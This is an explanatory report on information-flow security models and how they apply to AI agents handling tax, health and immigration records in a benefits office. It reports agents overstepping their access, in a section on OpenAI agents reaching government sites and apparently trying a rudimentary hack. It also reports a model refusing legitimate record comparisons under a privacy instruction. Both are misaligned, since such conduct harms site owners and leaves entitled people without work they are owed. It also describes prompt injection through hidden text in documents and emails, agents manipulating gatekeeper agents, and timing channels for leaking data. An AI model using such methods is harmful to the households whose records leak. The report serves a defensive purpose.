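The join is also written ⊔. A is not allowed to read the result because it could reveal something from the second file, and D is not allowed to read it because it could reveal something from the first.

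Denning's own illustration was a system holding medical, financial and criminal records, which is close to the food-assistance case. Suppose the state assigns readers to its three record sets as follows:

| Information | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Tax records | Household, caseworker, auditor, tax clerk |
| Health records | Household, caseworker, auditor, nurse |
| Immigration records | Household, caseworker, status clerk |
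| Anything derived from tax and health records | Household, caseworker, auditor |
| Anything derived from all three | Household, caseworker |

The agent's decision on a case derives from all three sets, so only the household and the caseworker may read it. The payments office has to put money on the household's card, but it can't receive even the word "eligible" without an exception to the rules.

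Three record sets produce eight possible combinations, and each additional set doubles the number. This growth is manageable when most combinations can go unused. Sandhu describes a lattice, based on military practice, that used only 21 of its 1,024 possible labels.

Labels also have to cover information that is revealed without being copied. Denning gives the example of the line "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out nonzero. If b is unchanged when the program ends, an observer knows that a was not zero, even though the program never carried out the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Similarly, if the food-assistance agent sends a certain letter only to households with a disabled member, the absence of a letter also reveals something about a household to anyone watching the mail. The label on the health records must therefore cover both the letter and its absence.

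Denning proposed checking a program's information flows before it runs. One advantage is that this avoids refusals during the run, which can leak information. For example, a program could attempt a forbidden operation only when a secret value is 1, and the program's owner could learn the value from the log of failed attempts.

### Noninterference

Bell and LaPadula's rules describe a mechanism for preventing illegal flows, but they don't define the absence of such flows, as Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* points out. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied a definition in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes one part of a system as noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later sees.

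To put this in symbols, let w be a sequence of actions by everyone using the system. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with all the actions of a secret group removed, and let out(w, u) be what an outside user u sees after w. The group doesn't interfere with u if, for every possible sequence w:

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

Suppose a nurse adds a diagnosis to a file and a payments clerk then asks how many cases are waiting. The test is to run the system again without the nurse's action. If the clerk sees 41 cases with the diagnosis and 40 without it, the nurse has interfered, even though the clerk never opened a health record.

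This rules out not only copying but also implicit flows, error messages that reveal secrets, and leaks through a shared disk that fills up when someone works on secret files. It also rules out timing signals, provided the description of what u sees includes when each answer arrives. Information may still flow from u to the secret group.

The definition compares two runs, only one of which happens, so an auditor can't tell from even a complete log alone whether information leaked. Assurance requires analyzing how the system would behave under every sequence of actions.

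Full noninterference is too strict for the food-assistance agent. Approval sometimes depends on a household's health records, so an agent that does its job correctly must let those records affect what the payments office receives. At most, the state could require that nothing besides the approval reach that office.

### The Chinese Wall

Sometimes a person may safely read either of two files but not both. Fixed clearances in a lattice can't express this, because under Denning's definition of the join, a reader who may receive information labelled A and information labelled B may also receive the combination. The Chinese Wall model, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989, makes permission depend on what a person has already read. It is based on how financial and consulting firms keep staff who advise one client away from the confidential files of that client's competitors.

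Under a Chinese Wall policy, a firm keeps a separate set of files for each client and groups competing clients into conflict-of-interest classes. According to UT Austin's *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a person may open a client's file if they have already opened that client's files, or if they haven't opened any files in that client's conflict class.

Suppose a firm advises two rival banks, Bank A and Bank B, as well as an oil company. A new consultant, Priya, may open any client's files on her first day. She starts with Bank A, and from then on the system blocks her from Bank B's files. Her rank and clearance haven't changed, and if she had started with Bank B, she would have lost access to Bank A instead. She can still work for the oil company. Her colleague Marcus opens Bank B's files, so the firm can serve both banks with different people.

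The reading rule alone wouldn't stop Priya from copying Bank A's lending plans into the oil company's folder, where Marcus could read them if he also worked for the oil company. The model therefore lets a person write to one client's files only if they can't read identifiable information about any other client. Once Priya has read files from both Bank A and the oil company, she can't write to either.

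That is a severe restriction for a consultant whose job is to write reports. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, proposed relaxing the writing rule and adding new walls as information moves. Priya could then write to the oil company's folder, but Marcus might lose access to it as a result. Sandhu instead separates the consultant from the programs she runs. One program can work only on Bank A's files and another only on the oil company's, so each can safely write to its own client's files. The wall also works only if each person has a single identity in the system, because a consultant with two logins could use each to open a different bank's files.

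A state could put health and immigration records in the same conflict class, so that an agent that had read one could never read the other. The agent then couldn't compile a list of clinics attended by people with an insecure immigration status, but it also couldn't decide a case that needed both kinds of record. The rule limits only which records each reader can open, so two people who have each read one set can still tell each other what they learned.

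### Label creep and declassification

Labels tend to get stricter as programs combine data, a problem called label creep, because a join can add restrictions but never remove them. Denning describes systems in which a file's label never becomes less restrictive, even if a program replaces everything in the file with public data. Similarly, trust labels tend to fall. The MITRE report considers a "low-water mark" policy, in which a program becomes only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy thing it has read. A program can lose the right to change files it needs, and only a restart can restore it. If files lose trust in the same way, careless use can leave every program and file at the lowest level.

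Suppose the state wants to know how many households it approved last month. The count depends on every household's file, so only someone allowed to read all the files may read the count. That excludes every household, since each may read only its own file, and any caseworker who may read only her assigned cases. It could turn out that nobody is allowed to see the count, even though it reveals almost nothing about anyone. A manager might then let everyone in the office read every file, which would remove the compartments.

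Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested an AI agent with secrecy and trust labels. They found that flow control reduced successful attacks to zero on one benchmark but also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from trust checks, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on information from outside.

The remedy for label creep is declassification, an authorized release of restricted data, or of something derived from it, to more readers. Sandhu describes a "sanitizing" program that may read secret data and release a cleaned version to the public, although no other program may send data directly from secret to public. This is an exception in the theory because it breaks the lattice's rule that information may go directly anywhere it may go in steps. The guarantee then depends on how well the sanitizing program works.

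Somebody also has to decide who may authorize a release. An army has a chain of command for this, but a tax agency and a health department may have no common superior. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov addressed that problem in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997). In their model, every owner of data attaches its own list of readers, and only that owner can relax it. A food-assistance decision might have this label:

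{tax agency: caseworker, auditor; health department: caseworker, nurse}

Only the caseworker is on both agencies' lists, so only the caseworker may read the decision. If the tax agency adds the payments office to its list, the payments office still can't read the decision until the health department does the same. Neither agency has to trust the other's judgment or hand its data to a central administrator.

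The model does not specify who should count as an owner. A household gets a veto only if the designers give it its own list. Under US law, who controls disclosure depends on the record. An agency can declare a new "routine use" for its Privacy Act records, but only Congress can add an exception for tax returns.

An authorized owner can still be tricked into releasing data. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter condition called robust declassification, which allows data to go to readers outside the list only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. A release prompted by hidden text in an uploaded pay stub would fail this condition.

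Small releases also add up. Suppose a custodian of tax records will answer only whether a household's monthly income is below a figure the agent chooses. If the income is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 8,191, the agent can ask whether it is below 4,096, then halve the remaining range with each question. After 13 answers it knows the income to the dollar. The custodian can prevent this by answering only for the official income limit and only once per application, but a label that permits yes-or-no answers doesn't impose either restriction.

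### Covert channels

A covert channel passes information through something that nobody built for communication. Sandhu gives the example of a Secret program that takes up a large amount of the computer's memory. If an unclassified program then requests memory and is refused, it can detect that the Secret program is holding it. By taking memory to signal 1 and freeing it to signal 0, the Secret program can send an entire file without writing to anything. Sandhu reports that such channels can carry several million bits per second if designers do not try to limit them.

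Programmers found these channels in Multics, an operating system designed with strong security. The site Multicians describes one that relied on page faults, which delay a program while the computer fetches data that isn't in its main memory. For short messages, it was about as fast as electronic mail. The sending program read data it had permission to read, and the receiving program measured delays in its own work, so neither broke the rules.

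Closing such a channel can waste processor time. To stop programs from signalling through their demand for the processor, Multics would have had to reserve time for secret work and leave the processor idle whenever the secret programs didn't need it. An office might reasonably tolerate a slow channel instead, but even a slow channel can leak a short secret. A hijacked agent that took two seconds to answer for households with insecure immigration status, and one second for everyone else, would disclose the most dangerous fact in each household's file with a single bit.

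Denning deliberately left covert channels out of her model, and Sandhu treats them as an engineering problem that lattice rules can't solve. Noninterference can include them in principle, but only those that the person describing the system has thought of.

### Inference from permitted data

People can infer protected information by combining data they are allowed to see, without a hidden channel or a broken rule. The best-known demonstration is by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers a file of hospital records. The agency had removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), full birth date and sex. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which contained the same three facts along with names and addresses. Six people on the list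 shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital records. The unique match was strong evidence but not proof on its own, because the voter list left out unregistered residents.

Sweeney estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth were likely to single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006), using the 2000 census.

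A rough calculation shows why both figures are so high. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. In a ZIP code with 10,000 residents spread evenly across those combinations, a given person has about an 84% chance of being the only one with their combination. With 30,000 residents, the chance is about 60%. Real ages aren't evenly spread, but the result doesn't depend on anything unusual about the people. Even Golle's lower estimate leaves a majority exposed, so it doesn't strengthen the case for publishing such a file.

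Labels don't solve this problem, because if the hospital file without names and the voter list are both public, their join is public too. Denning noted that a database could separately control access to names, salaries and the pairing of the two, so a reader could see the salaries without learning who earned which. That works for a pairing that the designer has anticipated and the system can control. But Sweeney linked the hospital file to the voter list outside the agency's system, and the agency didn't own the voter list.

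An agency could release only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, which would make each combination much more common. But the file would be less useful to researchers, and the protection might fail later if someone published another list with more detail.

### Which threats does the theory address?

Flow rules are strongest against an outside attacker who takes over a program, because they hold however the program behaves. If hidden text in a pay stub made the food-assistance agent try to send health records to a stranger, the system would block the message. To get the records out, the attacker would need a covert channel or a release that the rules permit. But an attacker who stole a caseworker's login could read whatever the caseworker could.

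Even this protection requires ordinary software outside the model to enforce the rules, because the agent isn't predictable enough. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that traditional guarantees depend on components that behave the same way every time, which a language model doesn't. A model guarding the records might refuse 99% of improper requests, and an attacker could keep looking for one it allows.

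The theory mostly assumes that people with clearance will not leak. Narrow labels could keep a caseworker from opening her former partner's file, but if she is entitled to open it, no rule about files can stop her from repeating its contents over the telephone.

Trust labels protect an agent from some mistakes by keeping unreliable data out of important decisions, but they can't correct faulty reasoning from reliable data. They would not have stopped Robodebt, because the tax records were accurate and the welfare agency could lawfully receive them.

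Flow rules offer no protection from the institution that sets the labels. Girrens and Wang assume that whoever deploys an agent configures its labels and policies honestly. Bell and LaPadula's two rules depend on a similar assumption, since a system could satisfy both and still show everything to everyone by marking every file unclassified before answering each request. Under such rules, the Census Bureau's wartime list for the Secret Service would count as an authorized declassification, because Section 1402 had already changed who was allowed to read the data.

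## Why are barriers built for people and programs harder to keep around AI agents?

Most offices give each employee and program a set of permissions rather than using flow rules, and they also depend on limits that nobody had to design. A caseworker reads slowly, forgets most of what she reads and doesn't mistake the text of a pay stub for an instruction. An eligibility program reads only the number in the income field. An AI agent can read anything the caseworker can, at close to the program's speed, without the limits that made both fairly easy to contain.

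### Records that act as instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text. Permission checks don't help much because they establish whether the agent may open a file, and the agent keeps that permission after hidden text has changed what it is trying to do.

Security researchers demonstrated a leak of this kind, EchoLeak, and made it public in June 2025. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, which dates the case to 2024, explains that a prompt hidden in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations. The agent treated the new request and its old memories as the same context, so attackers could obtain the information without a password by getting the agent to read their text.

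Hidden text that works on one copy of an agent will probably work in every office that runs the same model in the same way. People fall for fraudulent emails too, but a fraudster has to persuade each employee separately, and an employee who hesitates can ask a colleague. Screening applicants' documents would block only one route of attack, because New America also describes attackers placing instructions in the descriptions of software tools, which the model reads and the user normally never sees.

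### One context for every record

Anything in a model's context, the text it is working from, can influence anything it writes. Suppose the food-assistance agent opens a health record to see whether a household member counts as disabled, and then writes to an employer to confirm the household's wages. The diagnosis is still in the context, so the letter might mention it or ask about absences that only someone who had read it would ask about. An ordinary program that fills in a wage form can't make this mistake, because the form has no field for a diagnosis.

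This also removes the point where someone could object. Under the 1988 matching law, officials must approve an agreement before two agencies compare their files. An agent that reads three records in a row can make the same comparison while answering a question, without anyone having planned a match.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents identify people when nobody asks them to. The study used 60 pairs of tables, one anonymous and one identified, with ten records in each. Exactly one person appeared in both tables of a pair. The tables shared five kinds of detail, two of them rare enough to pick that person out. The user asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write product reviews spend more over time. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%.

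This experiment shows that a question about customers in general can produce a finding about one customer. It doesn't show that agents join records for no reason, because the questions needed both tables. The tables were also tiny, and a real file would contain many people with similar details. GPT-5's low rate suggests that the behaviour isn't inevitable. But the rate rose to 85% when the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, so GPT-5 evidently could make the link.

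An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate on the harmless questions from 77% to 7%, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user named a person to look for, the same instruction cut the task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45. Ko and colleagues attribute this larger drop to the model refusing legitimate comparisons as well. Such refusals would hinder work like investigating benefits fraud.

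### Practical obscurity

In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the FBI to give journalists a person's rap sheet, a list of arrests and criminal charges. Much of the information in a rap sheet is public in courthouses or police stations, but the Court recognized a privacy interest in its "practical obscurity," since anyone without the rap sheet would have to search offices all over the country to collect the same information.

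Searching for information used to take so much work that it protected people, just as an accidental silo does, and nobody had to maintain that protection. Language models now do much of that work, and researchers have measured how well they do it.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%. It gave a wrong name 25 times and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

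They also built a system for searching in bulk. A model summarizes each account, and software converts the summaries into lists of numbers to find similar ones quickly. A model then picks the best of the 100 closest candidates, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct. A method adapted from an earlier attack on anonymous Netflix ratings found 0.1%. Having more accounts to search gave less protection than one might expect. At a looser setting, where 90% of answers were correct, the share found fell only from 68.3% among 1,000 accounts to 55.2% among 89,000.

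These results probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to stay anonymous. People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Every LinkedIn profile in the bulk test also had a matching account to find. People who have written more are also easier to identify. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users by the films mentioned in their posts, they found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

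Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether newer models could identify people from interviews. For 822 people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit, they collected facts from web pages those people had linked to and had a model write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work. They then removed the direct identifiers and told agents to find out who was speaking. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews, taking between 41 seconds and a little over four minutes on average.

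Two of their findings matter especially for compartments. Removing names did little to protect the speakers. On 143 interviews that at least one agent had already solved, masking names and places with software lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one agent still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and a span of years. Cutting off web access didn't remove the risk either. Three models with no search tool still identified 15% to 28% of the speakers in the full set from knowledge learned in training, which a barrier around an agency's files can't remove.

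The rate for real documents is harder to establish. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some correct matches may have gone unverified, but the gap is too large to justify applying the 48% figure to the public at large.

Most people who apply for food assistance have no website describing their career, so a stranger with only a search engine would often fail to identify them from a case note. The government could do so more easily because it can compare the note with tax, health and immigration files. Scott (2026) argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that AI lets the government analyze bulk data on Americans without the limits of manual sorting. Scott works for EPIC, a privacy group that wants Congress to restrict such analysis, and gives no measurements. The experiments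 support the premise about labour, but they can't show how the government will use AI. Many agents could process the IRS's responses to ICE in an afternoon, a job that would have taken one employee months.

Errors also affect people outside the file. When the right name appeared in the search results but the agent still chose wrongly, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. In a benefits office, that person could be investigated for fraud without ever having applied for benefits.

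### Memory that outlasts the task

Developers often give agents a memory, notes that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. In an example from New America, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, while helping the same user apply for disability accommodations, the assistant brings up that request without prompting and uses it to recommend insurance coverage. The user may be grateful, but the assistant has taken health information shared for one purpose and used it for another.

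The same thing could happen in the food-assistance office. In March the agent opens a health record to check a deduction and saves a note that someone in the household is on dialysis. In June a caseworker asks it to check the family's immigration documents, and the note is loaded back into its context. The permission system records only a request for an immigration file. The note would still be there even if the health department had withdrawn the agent's access in April. A Chinese Wall, which makes access depend on what a reader has already opened, would have to treat every use of the note as another reading of the health file.

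A caseworker's memory fades and isn't available to the whole office, as a shared agent's can be. The household may also be unable to find out what the agent has kept. New America points out that if people can't see an agent's memory, they can't review it, correct it or take back their permission.

New America blames much of this on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. This seems to overstate the protocol's role. The protocol makes connections easier, but the developer still decides whether an agent keeps notes and for how long. The evidence is also weaker than for re-identification, because apart from EchoLeak it consists mostly of plausible scenarios.

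### Harmless permissions that combine

Offices usually review permissions one at a time. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this can miss two kinds of power. One is gatekeeping, where an agent can't open sensitive data but can approve somebody else's access to it. The other is composition, where an agent's reach also depends on what the agents it can influence are able to do.

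A barrier can fail when agents' permissions combine. Suppose one agent is allowed to read health records and write to a shared folder, and another is allowed to read the folder and send email outside the agency. Together they can send a health record to an outsider, though neither could do so alone.

A less obvious risk is that an agent can influence the gatekeeper that controls its own access, which Parisel calls "decision manipulation". Suppose an intake agent summarizes each application and may open a health record once a second agent approves. The second agent bases its decision on the intake agent's summary. If hidden text in a pay stub takes over the intake agent, that agent can use the summary to make a false case for opening any file. A reviewer might miss this risk and consider the approving agent the safest in the office, because it can't open health records itself.

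Parisel also proposes a way to search for such combinations before anyone switches the agents on. It starts with a tree of the whole organization, with the files at the ends of the branches. For two different files, let D be the depth of the lowest branch they share, counting the top of the tree as 0, and let F be a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the files. The distance between them is:

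d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

For two sensitive files with F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, if they belong to the same department, one level below the top. If they belong to different departments and share only the top of the tree, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875.

The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something the second reads, and the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read must reach a threshold the organization sets. Agents that can message each other directly get arrows both ways if their permissions are far enough apart. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

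Suppose the summaries belong to the benefits department, and the approval agent also reads the health department's access rules. With F = 1.75, the arrow from the intake agent to the approval agent has a score of 0.875, well above the threshold of about 0.22 that Parisel uses in a worked example. Because the approval agent also controls what the intake agent can open, the method would flag the pair.

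This screening method does not show that agents have combined their permissions in this way. It deliberately counts paths that may never carry anything harmful, and the organization has to choose the sensitivity values and the threshold. If the folder, the health records and the email account all belonged to one small unit, the distances could be too short to produce an arrow, and the method would miss an equally bad leak. Parisel leaves such local cases to ordinary access controls.

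Human offices have the same problem and have long used separation of duties to address it. Agents make it worse mainly because they exchange free text. When one conventional program sends another an income figure, the figure may be false, but it can't carry a persuasive argument. An agent's report to another agent can include instructions as well as facts, so any channel agents use to share work can also be used to influence them.

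### OpenAI's agents and government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two websites of the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or nonpublic information, and no changes to the SEC's data or systems.

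The same day, the AI research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said it found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the attempt to OpenAI's agents more firmly than Transluce did. Transluce also found activity aimed at other agencies, including the Justice and Commerce departments, and at websites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

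OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research, in which agents read public web pages to answer questions. It was reviewing Transluce's report and notifying organizations whose systems may have been affected, but stressed that a notice did not necessarily mean there had been a security incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. He said the most severe event so far was still the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, for which OpenAI had accepted responsibility in July.

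The data in the cases OpenAI confirmed were public, so no compartment failed, and the episode is better evidence about permissions than about compartments. Web access granted for research let the agents do things their operator had not expected. An agency can encounter such an agent even if it has never deployed one.

### The case for opening silos to agents

Agents are most useful when they can read data from different systems. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes this argument for businesses in *Tear Down Data Silos!*. If one vendor's software records that a customer clicked on an email and another's records that the customer later bought something, an agent that can read both can work out whether the emails lead to sales. Ng says that one software vendor wanted more than $20,000 for a key that would give his team's software access to the team's own customer data. He believes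 that vendors set such prices to keep customers from leaving and to sell them the vendors' own agents.

Ng is right that many silos protect a vendor's income rather than anyone's privacy. But his examples concern data that a business already controls, and the customer who clicked on the email has no say in how it is used. His argument is harder to apply to a tax agency and a health department, which collected their records under different laws. Combining those records can still benefit the people they describe. The family of three with a disabled member qualifies for food assistance only if the agent has information about both the disability and the income.

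Defenders of agents can add that an office can limit and record an agent's work more exactly than an employee's. All of an agent's requests for data pass through ordinary software, which can log each one and refuse any outside the current case. A log can't capture what a caseworker noticed on the screen or told a colleague. Wen and Li give some evidence that such records are useful. When they instructed agents not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but its searches had turned up the speaker's name in 62% of the interviews. Nearly all of its answers still described the identifying evidence, so a supervisor who checked them only for names would have thought the instruction had worked perfectly.

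However, a log helps only if somebody reads it. Transluce, an outside lab, used data on the open web to find new details of the agents' activity on government websites and reported them to OpenAI.

Exact limits and good logs work best against the mixing of records in one context and against memory. An agent that receives only a tax record can't repeat a diagnosis from the health file, and an office can erase an agent's notes after each case, which it can't do with a caseworker's memory. Limits and logs only partly address the loss of practical obscurity. Reviewers can use logs to catch an agent looking up people it has no reason to identify, but not if the only reviewer is the office that ordered the search. Limits and logs don't stop hidden instructions from redirecting an agent, though tight limits reduce the damage. They help least with combined permissions, because each permission in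 the gatekeeping example would pass an exact review on its own.

Limiting an agent to one set of records prevents it from mixing those records with others, but it also removes the access across systems that made the agent worth having.

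## How far can an agent's access be cut to its task?

An agent can work across several systems without being able to read everything in them if its permissions cover only what the current task needs and end when the task does. Most organizations instead grant their employees access by role, so every caseworker can open the same files all year, whichever case they are working on.

Assigning permissions by role was a compromise, because changing an employee's permissions for every task takes too much time and coordination, as Noyan (2026) explains in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Roles can leave people with many permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. Most caseworkers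 never use their extra permissions, but a hijacked agent could use all of them within minutes.

An agent's task usually arrives as written text, so software can read it and work out the permissions before the agent starts. Noyan argues that an agent is easier to govern than an employee in this one respect.

### One application, step by step

Suppose the food-assistance agent has to check the family of three with a disabled member, listed in the state's system as household 4417. The state's case software writes the task, which is to check income, disability and immigration status for the household's June application. The software should write it before the agent opens anything the family uploaded, because hidden text in a pay stub could otherwise lead to a request for wider access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes the same precaution for coding agents, where software sets an upper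 limit on the task's permissions before any text from files or tools is available.

The next step is to derive the permissions. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), designers can limit which tools the agent sees, when it may use each one, what inputs it may supply, how much data comes back, and what it may pass to another agent. For household 4417, a reasonable design might be:

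| Source | The agent would get | It would not get |
|---|---|---|
| Application | This household's form and pay stubs | Other households' applications |
| Tax records | Yearly income of the adults who applied | Full returns, earlier years, other people's returns |
| Health records | Whether a named member counts as disabled | Diagnoses, clinics, prescriptions |
| Immigration records | Whether each applicant has an eligible status, and until when | Addresses, case history, relatives |
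| Actions | Write a recommendation for the caseworker | Change the eligibility record, email anyone, open another case |

The income test depends on whether someone in the household is disabled, but not on the diagnosis, so the agent needs only a yes or no. Tax records are harder to use because a yearly total can't establish what a family earned in a given month. Robodebt made the mistake of treating yearly totals as if they could. A mismatch should therefore only lead the agent to recommend asking for more pay stubs.

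A credential service then issues a token, a temporary key that covers only this household and these fields and expires after perhaps 20 minutes. Ordinary software between the agent and the records checks every call against the token. The agent can retrieve household 4417's disability status, but a request for household 4418's fails whatever reason the agent gives.

Developers can easily miss this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks limit which tools an agent can use but, by default, don't check whether each call is authorized. An agent with a tool for looking up households could then look up any household in the state.

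Finally, the service cancels the token when the agent files its recommendation. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement, because a system can evaluate every call correctly and still leave the agent with access it no longer needs. Cancelling the token doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so the data it has read needs its own controls.

### How often the permissions come out wrong

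In September 2026, Noyan tested how well software can derive permissions from a task, using 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing the minimum it needed from a set of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. A much larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, took the same test after seeing six examples.

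RoBERTa-large gave too much access on 23% of the tasks and too little on 21%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too much on 42% and too little on 11%. Neither model was clearly better, so an office choosing between them would have to decide which mistake is worse for its work.

Noyan also measured how much exposure each method removed. Each permission counted for three points if it was in the most dangerous group, two if it was in the middle group and one if it was in the safest, so an agent with all 15 permissions scored 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding limits based on the task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

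The gap is large enough to make a good case for task-based permissions, but the 84.4% overstates how well the system worked. The measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so an agent with no permissions at all would score 100%. At the setting that produced the 84.4%, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short and reach a precision of at least 0.90, and no setting met both conditions. All the tasks were legitimate, so the test didn't measure how the models would handle a task description altered by an attacker.

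Noyan would rather give an agent too little access than too much, because an attacker can't use a permission the agent doesn't have. That makes sense for a company, but in a benefits office a failed task may delay a family's food money. The office could reduce this harm by sending the case to a caseworker whenever the agent lacks a permission, and by never treating the agent's failure to get a record as evidence against the household.

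Some of the errors came from the list of permissions. Permission to read the database alone accounted for 25% of the cases of excess access at Noyan's recommended setting. If one permission covers both safe and dangerous reads, no model can grant only the safe ones. A food-assistance office could avoid much of this problem because its tasks are repetitive. Officials could list the fields needed for each type of case in advance, so no model would have to guess.

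### Progent and MiniScope

General-purpose agents get less predictable tasks and often discover what they need only after starting. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed *Progent* for this situation. Its policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and the inputs the agent may give it. One rule might allow the income tool only for household 4417. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, then compares the old and new policies. If P is the set of calls the old policy allows and P′ the set the new one allows, the change is a narrowing when:

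P′ ⊆ P

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's access, but a change that allows new calls needs approval. Suppose the agent finds that someone in the household has a second job and requests a search of the state's wage database. Somebody has to approve that request because it would widen the agent's access. Once the agent has the employer's name, Progent can restrict the search to that employer without approval. Hidden text may lead the model to propose a wider policy, but it can't make the solver classify that change as a narrowing.

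On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's emails, files and web pages, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another test, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results are strong, especially since Shi and colleagues set the system to accept every request for wider access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, an older model that is easy to mislead. Against an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so a state using a newer model would probably gain less from Progent.

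Relying on people to review permission requests carefully would be unwise. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users approved without reading, since most of the requests may have been proper. But someone who has approved fifty in a row may well stop reading. Progent helps by asking less often. Only 6% of its policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. Even at that rate, an office whose agents made 10,000 policy changes a day would have 600 requests to review. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building the explanation for the reviewer from facts that the credential service holds, because an attacker may control the agent's own account of why it needs access.

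MiniScope relies less on a language model's judgment. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, objected that other systems either needed experts to write policies by hand or used language models to confine agents, which gives no firm guarantee. MiniScope starts from the permissions that online services already define, some of which include others. Permission to manage a calendar, for example, includes permission to read it. Given the agent's plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of permissions that covers every call. Roughly, if c is the cost assigned to a permission and x is 1 for a permission it grants and 0 otherwise, it solves:

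minimize Σ c·x, so that at least one granted permission covers each call

It also keeps the reusable credentials away from the agent and makes the requests on the agent's behalf, as Zhou and Zhang describe.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have two minimal sets of permissions, neither narrower than the other. For example, the food-assistance agent might be able to confirm a wage either from a tax record or by asking the employer. The tax record shows the agent more about the family, but asking the employer reveals that a worker has applied for food assistance. The principle of least privilege doesn't determine which is better, so somebody has to decide which disclosure matters more.

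### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

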